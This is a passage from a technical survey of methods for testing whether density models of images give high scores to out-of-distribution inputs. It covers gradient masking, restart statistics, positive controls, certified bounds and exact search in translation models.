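The unrestricted search by Arvinte and colleagues also failed to reach the highest density. They made seven single-colour images by hand and scored them with the accurate solver. Their log-densities ranged from 4.63 to 7.55 nats per dimension, while the example from gradient ascent over all valid pixels reached 3.72. The best single-colour image scored 3.83 nats per dimension higher than that example, or about 11,800 nats over the whole image. Black images with smooth patterns added scored between 6.61 and 7.46, so high scores are not confined to perfectly flat images.

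All seven flat colours were in the search set, and nothing in the objective steered the search away from them. The search started from a flat colour, uniform grey, but ended at an image whose PNG file is more than thirty times as large as those of the hand-built images.

One possible cause is that the unrestricted search had not fully converged after 500 steps. Another is that it maximised the fast estimate of the log-density. That estimate was 4.88 for its final image, but the paper does not report fast estimates for the flat colours. The 3.72 figure also comes from a single example, so other runs may have done better. Still, this run stopped well below the maximum of the accurate log-density.

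The flat colours weaken the evidence for the claim Arvinte and colleagues were testing, that no complex image scores highly, but they do not refute it. If ascent can miss known simple images that score highly, it may also miss complex ones that nobody has built.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking can make the gradient useless for the search even when higher-scoring inputs exist. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes of masking, and each has a counterpart in density models.

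- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because of a step that cannot be differentiated or because of numerical instability. In the original PixelCNN, looking up the probability of a pixel's level is such a step.
- Stochastic gradients depend on random numbers drawn during the calculation, so a single draw can point the wrong way. The random vectors used to estimate the divergence in a diffusion model have this effect.
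- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very long chains of computation, such as a solver with hundreds of steps.

They also give a remedy for each. For a step without a derivative, the program uses the original step to compute the score but replaces it with a similar smooth function to compute the gradient. For randomness, it averages the gradient over many draws. For long chains, it changes variables so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the chain.

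Arvinte and colleagues took the divergence of their random-region runs as a sign of gradient masking, although an unsuitable step size could also explain it. In one run, the search that used only the prior did better than the search that used the full objective. The full search had more information and should not have done worse, so there was a problem with either its gradients or its settings.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking. Adapted to a density search, they are:

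- a single large step reaches higher scores than many small ones;
- a search without gradients does better than one with gradients;
- random sampling within S finds inputs that ascent missed;
- a much larger search set does not raise the best score;
- with no limit on the changes, the search still falls short of a score known to be attainable.

The unrestricted search shows the last of these signs, since it fell short of the flat colours.

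Comparing two searches can show that one of them missed inputs. Athalye and colleagues examined a defence called thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones. A direct search with gradients reduced the classifier's accuracy to 80 per cent, but images made to fool a different network reduced it to 67 per cent. The direct search had therefore missed many images that fooled the classifier.

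Masking can be present even when none of these signs appear. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, note that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although they do not cover every case. A search can also be weak without masking. In the example with two Gaussians, the gradient is exact everywhere, yet none of the comparisons between searches would reveal the missing peak.

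### More steps or more starts

A run can also stop too early. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that doubling the number of steps does not improve the result. This check detects unfinished runs, but extra steps rarely move a finished run into another basin.

An experiment on a classifier shows that a search can miss failures even when adding steps finds few new ones. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that increasing the number of steps to 100 reduced accuracy under attack only from 57.4 to 57.2 per cent. When an outside evaluator combined 100 steps with 1,000 random restarts, accuracy fell to 52.9 per cent. The evaluator used a subset of 1,000 test images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the choice of images probably does not explain the whole drop. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based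 Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also found that accuracy fell as the number of restarts rose.

### A search in the wrong place, or for the wrong thing

A null result covers only the inputs in S, and S may be too small to contain a counterexample. The noise search on Glow by Pope and colleagues is an extreme case. It almost certainly could not reach any image at 3.4 bits per dimension, however well the optimiser worked.

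The null result for complex images on the diffusion model has a similar gap, because none of the six searches looked for complex images across the whole pixel range. The search that rewarded complexity stayed close to a photograph, and the unrestricted search did not reward complexity.

A search can also fail because its objective is a poor proxy for the OOD criterion. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* found that many evaluations maximised a quantity that was a poor proxy for a successful attack, so even a perfect optimiser could fail.

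For example, suppose t is 2.33 nats per dimension and the search maximises the log-density plus a measure of high-frequency energy. The table shows three images the search could return.

| Image | Log-density | High-frequency energy | Objective | Complex by file size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-scale texture | 2.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | Yes |
| Fine texture | 2.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 | Yes |
| Flat colour | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 | No |

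The medium-scale texture is a counterexample to the claim about complex images. If S contains only the two textures, a perfect optimiser returns the fine one, which scores below the threshold. If S also includes the flat colour, the optimiser returns that instead. Reducing the weight on high frequencies helps when S contains only the textures, but it makes the flat colour even harder to outscore when S includes it. Solving the problem requires a better stand-in or a constraint that excludes simple images.

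### The record of classifier defences

In research on protecting classifiers from adversarial examples, null results have often come from weak searches. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, examined thirteen defences, including two that nobody had yet broken. The table gives the accuracy of five defended classifiers under the original search and a stronger one.

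| Defence | Original search | Stronger search | Main change to the search | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | A smooth substitute for the encoding | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | Gradients averaged over random transformations | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% | A simple substitute gradient for the density step | Athalye and colleagues |
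| Teacher-guided training | 60.15% | at most 1% | Network statistics held fixed, and more steps | Zimmermann and colleagues |
| Detector using internal activations | 99% | below 12% | A search aimed at the detector as well | Zimmermann and colleagues |

PixelDefend comes closest to a density search because its cleaning step raises an image's density. Its developers had judged the whole system too difficult to attack, citing vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. Athalye and colleagues attacked it by running the cleaning step as usual but computing the gradient as if that step left the image unchanged.

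The developers of the random resizing defence had called a stronger search computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues object in general to treating the computation a search needs as protection. They argue that a defence is no more robust than another just because it takes ten times as long to attack. The same applies to a diffusion model on which each run takes nearly five hours.

Searches designed for a particular defence have also failed to find inputs that defeat it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* studied thirteen defences, nearly all of which had already been tested with such a search, and defeated all of them. Its searches were consistently simpler than the original ones and used only well-known tools. The usual mistake in the original searches was to reuse a method that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

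The problem persists in recent work on purification, which uses a generative model to clean an image before classification. *Keep It Real* (2025) observes that evaluations often overstate a defence's robustness when they lack a strong test tailored to it. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which the AutoAttack collection overestimated the robustness of diffusion models because of masked gradients, but still uses it, with full gradients, to allow a fair comparison with other methods. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), images made to defeat one purifier also defeated others in the same family, although each purifier had looked robust on its own.

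These failure rates do not carry over to density models, because the defences were not a random sample and some had features designed to block gradients. Some null results also held up. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the claimed robustness of two defences based on adversarial training, which trains a classifier on the images that a search finds. The lesson for density models is that a search can fail because of its own faults, even when capable researchers have tried to make it strong.

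### What twenty failed starts rule out

Suppose that the basins of all counterexamples together hold a share q of the starting distribution. The probability that n independent starts all miss them is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest share that the null result leaves open at 95 per cent confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For twenty starts, q is 0.139, so the search could still have missed basins that hold 14 per cent of the starting distribution. Reducing q to 5 per cent takes 59 starts, and reducing it to 1 per cent takes 299. At nearly five hours per run, 299 runs on the diffusion model would take about two months on one graphics card.

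The formula requires independent starting points. Arvinte and colleagues started all their unrestricted runs from a uniform grey image, so twenty of those runs should count as little more than one in the formula.

The bound also applies to the starting distribution, not to S. In the two-Gaussian example, fewer than one in 10⁵⁶ starts from the main Gaussian would lead to the missing peak, so no feasible number of such starts could rule it out.

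### From a null result to a probability

Bayes' rule converts the power of a search into a probability that a counterexample exists. If π is the probability before the search and w is the power, the probability after a null result is

π(1 − w) / ( π(1 − w) + 1 − π )

The table gives the result for three prior probabilities.

| Power of the search | Prior 10% | Prior 50% | Prior 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
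| 20% | 8% | 44% | 88% |
| 50% | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| 90% | 1% | 9% | 47% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |

Suppose the prior probability that a counterexample exists is 50 per cent. A search that finds nothing lowers that probability to 9 per cent if it had a 90 per cent chance of finding a counterexample when one exists, but only to 44 per cent if it had a 20 per cent chance.

The prior probability that high-scoring out-of-distribution inputs exist should reflect what others have found. For a model of raw pixels and a criterion based on content, it should be close to 1, since several kinds of models have given flat colours high scores. If a search over all valid pixel values finds nothing in that case, the most likely explanation is a fault in the search. The prior for complex images is much harder to set, because nobody has clearly found a complex out-of-distribution image that scores highly or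 shown that none exist.

A search's power also depends on the kind of counterexample. Suppose that a counterexample, if there is one, is equally likely to have a broad basin or a very narrow one, and that the search would find 90 per cent of the broad kind and none of the narrow kind. Its overall power is then 45 per cent, and a null result reduces a prior probability of 50 per cent that a counterexample exists to 35 per cent. Unlimited restarts of this search could raise its overall power only to 50 per cent, which would still leave the probability at 33 per cent. Reducing it further requires a search that can find the narrow kind.

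### Positive controls

A tester can measure a search's power by running it where a target is known to exist. Zimmermann and colleagues developed such a test for classifiers. They replace the network's last layer with one trained to separate slightly altered copies of an image from a few copies altered as much as the search allows. The strongly altered copies are then successful attacks by construction. They run the original search on this modified network and score it by the share of images for which it finds an attack.

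The pass mark was 0.95, and the original searches for eleven of the thirteen defences scored below it. The search for the teacher-guided defence scored 0.04, meaning it missed a planted attack on 96 per cent of the images. A coding error had let the network's normalisation statistics change during the search. Fixing the error and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect score, and the corrected search then broke the real defence.

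Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the search worked, but the code that called it aimed at the wrong label, which the test could not detect. In the other, the planted attacks were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time. If the test is too hard, however, even a good search fails it. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and easing it until the search almost always succeeds. The tester then compares that success rate with the rate for random guessing with about the same number of tries. If the two rates are similar, the test has not shown that the search is effective.

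They warn that the test may be hard or impossible to adapt to classifiers that rely on generative models' likelihoods. A search for high density needs a different kind of control, and there are at least three options.

The simplest control uses hand-built images that score highly under the model. The tester starts the search elsewhere in S and checks whether it reaches at least the same score. The flat colours are one such control, and the search in the unrestricted example does not reach their score.

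Another option is to plant a peak in the formula:

p_new(x) = (1 − w) p(x) + w N(x; c, s²I)

Here c is a chosen OOD image, and N is a Gaussian around it with standard deviation s and weight w. With pixels scaled from −1 to 1, a weight of one in a billion and an s of 0.01 give a peak of about 3.7 nats per dimension, well above the test photograph's 2.33. If the model gives the surrounding images 0 nats per dimension, as it did for one of the noise images that Arvinte and colleagues scored, ascent leads to the peak only from within about 3.5 pixel levels (root mean square). Starts elsewhere will almost certainly miss it, so the tester can start runs at increasing distances from c and record where they stop finding the peak. This control tests the optimiser and its settings, but not the network's gradients, because the Gaussian's gradient does not pass through the network.

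To test those gradients as well, the tester can plant the peak in the network's weights by training a copy of the model further, with one OOD image repeated many times in the data, until the copy scores that image above t. The tester then searches the copy. Carlini and colleagues similarly recommend trying new attacks on deliberately broken models. The extra training may also change the density elsewhere, and the memorised image's peak may be narrower than one that arises in ordinary training.

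Power estimated from controls is uncertain. If the search finds 18 of 20 planted images, its estimated power is 90 per cent, but the lower 95 per cent confidence limit is 72 per cent. At 90 per cent power, a null result reduces a 50 per cent prior that counterexamples exist to 9 per cent. At 72 per cent power, it reduces it to 22 per cent. Both figures assume that real counterexamples are about as easy to find as the planted ones.

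### Raising the power of a search

Using different kinds of search adds more power than repeating one kind. Two searches that each have a power of 50 per cent have a combined power of 75 per cent if they fail independently, but only 50 per cent if they miss the same inputs. Carlini and colleagues therefore warn against running several nearly identical attacks, and recommend including at least one that doesn't use gradients.

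The objective can also vary between runs. For a diffusion model, one run can maximise the full log-density and another only its latent term. If the OOD criterion is based on content, each run can aim at a different target image. If it is based on complexity, runs can use different stand-ins for complexity that reward texture at different scales. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* found that changing the objective could greatly improve an attack, and that aiming at a specific target was sometimes easier than accepting any successful result.

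The endpoints of the runs also show whether more starts are worthwhile. By the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next start reaches a new peak is roughly the share of starts that ended at a peak no other start reached. If 8 of 20 starts ended at such peaks, that chance is about 40 per cent, and stopping would be premature. If all 20 ended at the same peak, the estimate is zero, but the search could still have missed peaks that only a small share of starts would reach. The estimate also doesn't measure how high the unseen peaks are.

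### Budget curves and the report of a null result

A budget curve plots the best score so far against the number of steps or starts. If the curve is still rising at the end, the search stopped too soon. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) proposes automatic checks, modelled on software testing, for misleading evaluations.

The tester can also plot the best score against the size of the search set. If each set contains the smaller ones, the true maximum cannot fall as the set grows. A fall in the measured curve therefore means that the search of the larger set missed a higher-scoring input, and the best input from the smaller set is a good extra starting point for searching the larger one. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the corresponding curve for classifiers until the attack always succeeds. For a density model, the tester can extend the curve until the search finds a counterexample,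 which shows how large a set the null result covers.

A report of a null result should give these curves, the settings and the results of the controls alongside the best score. Suppose that a tester ran 300 independent starts from house-number images, allowed changes of up to 16 pixel levels, and reached a best score of 2.29 nats per dimension against a threshold of 2.33. The search also found 18 of 20 planted images, and its best score last improved at start 287. Because none of the 300 starts crossed the threshold, starts that lead to a counterexample probably make up no more than about 1 per cent of the starting distribution. But the late improvement and the small gap of 0.04 nats per dimension suggest that a longer search might well cross the threshold.

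## What can prove that no such point exists

The best score a search reaches is only a lower bound on the highest score in S. Proving the claim requires an upper bound, a number U such that log p(x) ≤ U for every OOD input x in S. If U is at most t, no counterexample exists, and the proof is called a certificate.

The bound must exclude normal inputs. If t is the median score of held-out images, half of those images score above t, so no valid upper bound over all images can be as low as t. The proof therefore needs a criterion A that a computer can evaluate over whole regions, but nobody has a formula for "a person would not call this an animal or a vehicle". The certified detectors described below avoid this problem by covering only small regions around images already known to be OOD.

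### A slope bound and a grid

If the log-density changes by at most L nats per unit of distance (L is called a Lipschitz constant), no input within distance r of a scored point x can score more than log p(x) + Lr. If every input in S is within r of a scored grid point, the highest grid score plus Lr is an upper bound for all of S. To bound the scores of OOD inputs only, the tester can skip any part of the grid that covers no OOD inputs.

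This works well in two dimensions. If both coordinates run from −1 to 1, L is 10, and the bound may exceed the best grid score by 0.1 nats, then the distance r can be 0.01. That requires a grid spacing of 0.014, or about 20,000 points.

If the input has 3,072 dimensions, L is still 10, and the allowed excess is 0.1 nats per dimension (307 nats in total), the distance r can be as large as 30.7. But the corners of the pixel range are 55.4 from its centre, so a single point can't cover the range, and a grid with two points per coordinate has 2^3,072 points, or about 10^925.

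Real densities are also much steeper. For a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01 in every coordinate, the slope at a typical sample is about 5,500 nats per unit of distance. Using that slope as L, the grid needs 1,000 points per coordinate, or 10^9,216 in total, which is more work than scoring all 10^7,398 colour images with integer pixel values.

A grid is practical if S has few dimensions. In some of their searches on house numbers, Yoon, Choi and colleagues varied only four or five settings, such as rotation or brightness. Trying 100 values of each of four settings requires 100 million evaluations. At the speeds they reported, this would take about ten hours for an autoencoder and eleven days for Glow. The tester would still have to prove a limit on how fast the score can change with each setting.

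### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation passes a whole box of inputs through a network at once. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) introduced it as a way to train classifiers with guarantees. The method computes a lower and an upper limit for every value in each layer from the limits in the layer before. For a layer that computes ReLU(Wz + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, the new limits are

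upper′ = ReLU( W⁺ · upper + W⁻ · lower + b )

lower′ = ReLU( W⁺ · lower + W⁻ · upper + b )

where W⁺ contains only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. A negative weight turns a small input into a large output, so the upper limit uses the lower limit of that input.

Consider a small network with two inputs between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), score = h₁ + h₂

The upper limits are 2 for h₁ and 1 for h₂, so the score is at most 3, though its true maximum is 2. The bound is too high because h₁ reaches its limit only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ only when x₂ is 0. By the last layer, the method no longer accounts for both values depending on the same input.

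Branch and bound tightens the bound by splitting the box. If x₂ lies between 0 and 0.5, the limits are 1.5 and 1; if it lies between 0.5 and 1, they are 2 and 0.5. The bound is 2.5 in both halves, and with k equal pieces it is 2 + 1/k. Ten pieces are enough to prove that the score never exceeds 2.1. The algorithm discards each box whose upper bound is at most t and splits the others again. It also scores some points in each remaining box and stops with a counterexample if an OOD point scores above t. Splitting all 3,072 coordinates of an image once would give about 10^925 boxes, so the method is practical only if a few splits are enough.

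The bounds loosen with depth because the interval method loses information at every layer. For example, a layer that turns the pair (x, y) into ((x + y)/√2, (x − y)/√2) only reflects the plane, so applying it twice returns every point to where it started. If the inputs fill an upright square, the layer tilts that square, and the interval method encloses it in a new upright box √2 times as wide. After twenty such layers, the true outputs fill the original square, but the computed box is 1,024 times as wide.

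This is a serious problem for diffusion models. The accurate solver of Arvinte and colleagues evaluates its network about 4,000 times per image. If each evaluation widened the intervals by only 1 per cent, the final intervals would be about 10^17 times too wide. A certificate would also have to bound the divergence and the solver's error.

### Detectors built to carry guarantees

Some researchers have built detectors for which useful bounds are easy to compute. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) combines a classifier with two Gaussian mixtures of 100 components each. One mixture models the in-distribution images, and the other models a large, general collection of images that stands in for OOD inputs. Where the OOD mixture has a much higher density than the other, the combined classifier gives every class nearly the same probability.

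The density of a Gaussian mixture has a simple upper bound over a ball. For every x within distance R of a point x₀,

p(x) ≤ Σₖ αₖ exp( −max( d(x₀, μₖ) − R, 0 )² / (2σₖ²) )

where μₖ, σₖ and αₖ are the centre, width and peak height of component k, and d is the distance. The formula holds because no point in the ball can be closer to μₖ than d(x₀, μₖ) − R. If a component of width 1 has its centre at distance 10 and R is 4, its density in the ball is at least 18 nats below its peak.

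This is a true certificate for a density, but the model is crude. Wang and colleagues found that a single Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10 scores nearly all images of house numbers above photographs, so no bound can prove that they score lower. Meinke and Hein rely on the ratio of their two densities, bounding the numerator from above and the denominator from below.

The guarantee was tested on 200 images of uniform noise for each of five data sets: MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each image, the test computed the largest ball around it in which no class can get more than 1.1 times an equal share of the probability, which is 11 per cent with ten classes. The radii differ from image to image and use a distance scaled by the covariance of the training images, so they don't translate into a fixed number of pixel levels.

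Meinke and Hein then attacked other detectors inside these balls, with 500 steps and 50 restarts. Outlier Exposure, which trains a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a large set of OOD images, failed in every ball on all five data sets. The guarantee raised the classification error from 5.6 to 5.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 23.3 to 25.9 per cent on CIFAR-100.

Uniform noise is an easy case. Around real OOD images, the Gaussian mixtures' guarantees turned out to be empty. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) sought guarantees for such images in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*. They used interval bounds to compute an upper limit on a classifier's confidence when every pixel value can change by up to a fixed amount, and trained the network to lower that limit. Yoon, Choi and colleagues later defeated the resulting detector, GOOD, with geometric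 changes, which its guarantee doesn't cover.

The table shows the AUROC for separating normal images from OOD images by confidence. The guaranteed figure is the AUROC if the confidence on every OOD image were at its proven upper limit. The accuracies are listed first for an ordinary network, then for GOOD.

| Training set | Largest change, in pixel levels | Accuracy | OOD images | No attack | Under attack | Guaranteed |
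|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.5 | 99.4%, 98.7% | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.780 |
| MNIST | 76.5 | 99.4%, 98.7% | Letters | 0.990 | 0.538 | 0.033 |
| SVHN | 7.7 | 95.5%, 96.3% | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.6 | 90.1%, 90.1% | CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |

The true worst case lies between the values in the last two columns. For the SVHN detector, these are nearly equal, so the true worst case can be only slightly worse than the one the attack found. For letters against digits, they are far apart, and the worst case could be anything from mediocre performance to nearly total failure.

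The guaranteed AUROC on CIFAR-10 is worse than guessing, even for changes of less than three pixel levels. A version trained harder for the guarantee raised it to 0.542, but its AUROC without an attack fell to 0.700, compared with 0.843 for an ordinary network. The loss of accuracy is small by the standards of certified classifiers. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite an accuracy of 71.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 for an interval-trained classifier whose guarantee covers its class predictions under changes of two levels.

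These guarantees concern a classifier's confidence and hold only near chosen OOD images. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) continues this line of work.

Newer detectors can be robust without being certified. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) score 25 noisy copies of each image and combine the median score with a measure of how much the scores vary. Their best CIFAR-10 detector had an AUROC of 0.810 when an attack could raise the scores of OOD images by changing each pixel value by two levels, and 0.588 at eight levels. The attack ran for 40 steps and followed the gradient of the underlying score, so a stronger attack might lower these figures.

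"Certified" can also refer to a different guarantee. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), it means a limit on how often the detector rejects normal inputs when outliers contaminate the data it learns from. In one test where an attacker moved the outliers towards normal data, the rejection rate stayed within the limit throughout, but the share of outliers detected fell from 61.5 to 0.4 per cent.

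### Flow and diffusion densities

*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) uses a flow whose highest-density image can be found without a search. Its layers together stretch volume by the same factor everywhere, so the log-density of an image is the log-density of its latent vector plus a constant. The highest-scoring image is therefore the one decoded from the latent origin, and the images that score above a threshold t are exactly those decoded from a ball around the origin.

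A tester can therefore decode the origin and look at the picture. If the picture is OOD and scores above t, the claim is false. If it is not OOD, a proof must still show that nothing else in the decoded ball is OOD, which again requires a formula for criterion A.

Abu Zaid and colleagues used such sets to verify digit classifiers on typical digits, so their experiments do not certify a density filter. The images had only 10 by 10 pixels. As they enlarged the set of inputs, an exact solver reached its 200-second limit on a problem that a bounding method similar to interval propagation solved in 20 milliseconds. However, the bounding method can't produce a counterexample, and it gives no answer when its bounds are too loose.

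The approach does not extend to Glow, whose layers stretch volume by different amounts for different images. Lu and colleagues found that this stretching almost entirely determines which images Glow scores highly.

It is easier to prove that a density is finite. *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (2026) does this for an autoregressive flow in which each coordinate has a Gaussian with a minimum width σ_min. In d dimensions, the log-density is then at most

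−d log σ_min − (d/2) log 2π

That work concerns statistical inference, but the formula also applies to images. With pixels scaled from −1 to 1, a minimum width of 0.01 limits the score to 3.69 nats per dimension, well above the 2.33 that the test photograph scored in the diffusion experiments. Raising the minimum width to 0.039, or about five pixel levels, would lower the limit to 2.33. But this would also cap the scores of photographs, because the limit applies to every image.

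No certificate seems to exist for the log-density of a Glow-style flow or a diffusion model over a useful region of image space, though one may have been overlooked. Meinke and Hein said they used Gaussian mixtures because there was no direct way to control the likelihood of flows and VAEs far from the training data.

Smoothing partly avoids this problem because it needs no knowledge of the network. It replaces the log-density at x with the median log-density of many copies of x, each with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. An event that has an 84 per cent probability under the noise at x still has at least a 50 per cent probability after x moves by a distance of σ. The median score anywhere within that distance is therefore no higher than the 84th percentile of the noisy scores at x. Within 3σ, the limit is the 99.87th percentile.

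The guarantee covers only small changes to an image. Changing all 3,072 pixel values by two levels moves an image a Euclidean distance of about 111 levels, so a 3σ guarantee needs noise with a standard deviation of 37 levels to cover that change. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed score. The original density could still have a spike much narrower than the noise, because such a spike barely affects the median.

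### Volume and sampling bounds

Two weaker guarantees hold for every normalised density, however complicated the network. The first limits the volume of the high-scoring region. If the log-density exceeds t throughout a region R, then

1 ≥ ∫_R p(x) dx > e^t · volume(R)

so the volume of R is less than e^−t. (In terms of the density itself, p can exceed a value c only on a region of volume at most 1/c.) The bound does not apply to estimates that may fail to integrate to one, such as those from a network that predicts the divergence.

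For a threshold of 2.33 nats per dimension, or about 7,160 nats in total, the region takes up less than 10^−4,033 of the pixel range, so uniformly random images will never score that highly in practice. But that fraction of all possible colour images is still about 10^3,365 images, which is more than enough to include every flat colour and every existing photograph of a house number.

If people inspect n independent samples from the model and find none that is OOD, the probability that the model generates an OOD sample is at most about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence, by the formula used earlier for failed starts.

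Ten thousand samples from the model, none of them OOD, show that it gives OOD images at most about 0.03 per cent of its probability. This bound is useful if the model's purpose is to generate images, but it is of little use for a filter, because an attacker does not draw inputs from the model.

Neither bound excludes a small region of very high density. Suppose the model has stored a single image and gives it a probability of one in a million. Ten thousand samples would probably miss it, yet it takes only about 20 bits to encode, or 0.006 bits per dimension, which is a far better score than any photograph gets. The image also satisfies the volume bound, because it occupies only one cell in pixel space.

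A counterexample can exist even if its probability is far lower than that. A threshold of 2.33 nats corresponds to 3.64 bits per dimension, which an image reaches with a probability of about 10^−3,365, so ruling out such an image by sampling would take roughly 10^3,365 images.

### Exact search in translation models

For some discrete models, a computer can find the highest-scoring output with certainty. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) does this for neural machine translation. The model builds a translation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and scores it by summing the tokens' log-probabilities. Translation software normally uses beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of the best partial translations at each step.

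*Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, observes that beam search looks very simple for so large a space, so one might blame most bad translations on the search. Stahlberg and Byrne could test this because log-probabilities are negative, which means that adding a token always lowers the score. The score of a partial translation is therefore an upper bound on the score of every way to complete it. Their algorithm works as follows:

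```
best = score of the translation that beam search found
explore(partial translation):
    for each possible next token, the end marker first:
        add the token and its log-probability
        if the new score is below best: skip this branch
        if the token is the end marker: best = new score
        otherwise: explore(the longer partial translation)
```

"On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors: Cat Got Your Tongue?" used exact search to find a translation model's highest-scoring German output for each of 2,169 English sentences. Beam search that kept ten partial translations at each step missed this output for 57.7 per cent of the sentences, and widening the beam to 100 reduced this only to 53.6 per cent. For 51.8 per cent, the highest-scoring output was an empty translation.

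Exact search gave much worse translations than beam search, the usual method. The score on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, fell from 30.3 with beam search to 2.1 with exact search. Three other models also scored the empty translation highest for between 25.8 and 47.7 per cent of the sentences. Requiring a minimum length did not fix the problem, because many of the highest-scoring translations were then close to the minimum. Beam search had hidden this fault in the model because it failed to find the outputs with the highest scores.

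Pruning makes this feasible because it leaves relatively few partial translations to search. Suppose the empty translation has a probability of one in a thousand. The probabilities of all partial translations of a given length add up to at most one, so at most 1,000 of them can be at least that probable. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the algorithm can therefore skip all but at most 1,000 of the 32,000²⁰ possible sequences of twenty tokens.

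The search slows down when the best score is lower, because fewer branches fall below it and can be discarded. When Stahlberg and Byrne imposed length limits, they stopped the search on any sentence that took more than a day on one processor, and they report results with these limits for only 48 to 73 per cent of the test sentences.

The same algorithm is valid for an autoregressive image model such as PixelCNN++, which gives each pixel level a probability, but it would never finish. Flat colours averaged 0.25 bits per coordinate under the CIFAR-10 model of Serrà and colleagues, or 768 bits for the whole image. The limit from the counting argument is then 2^768, or about 10^231, partial images of each length. A typical photograph takes 2.21 bits per coordinate, so the algorithm could not discard it until about 350 of the 3,072 coordinates were filled in.

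This kind of pruning doesn't work for flows and diffusion models. They don't build an image from partial images that have their own scores, and because a continuous density can exceed one, fixing another coordinate can raise the score. To discard part of the image space, the algorithm would need an upper bound on the density there, and interval methods give bounds that are far too loose for these models.
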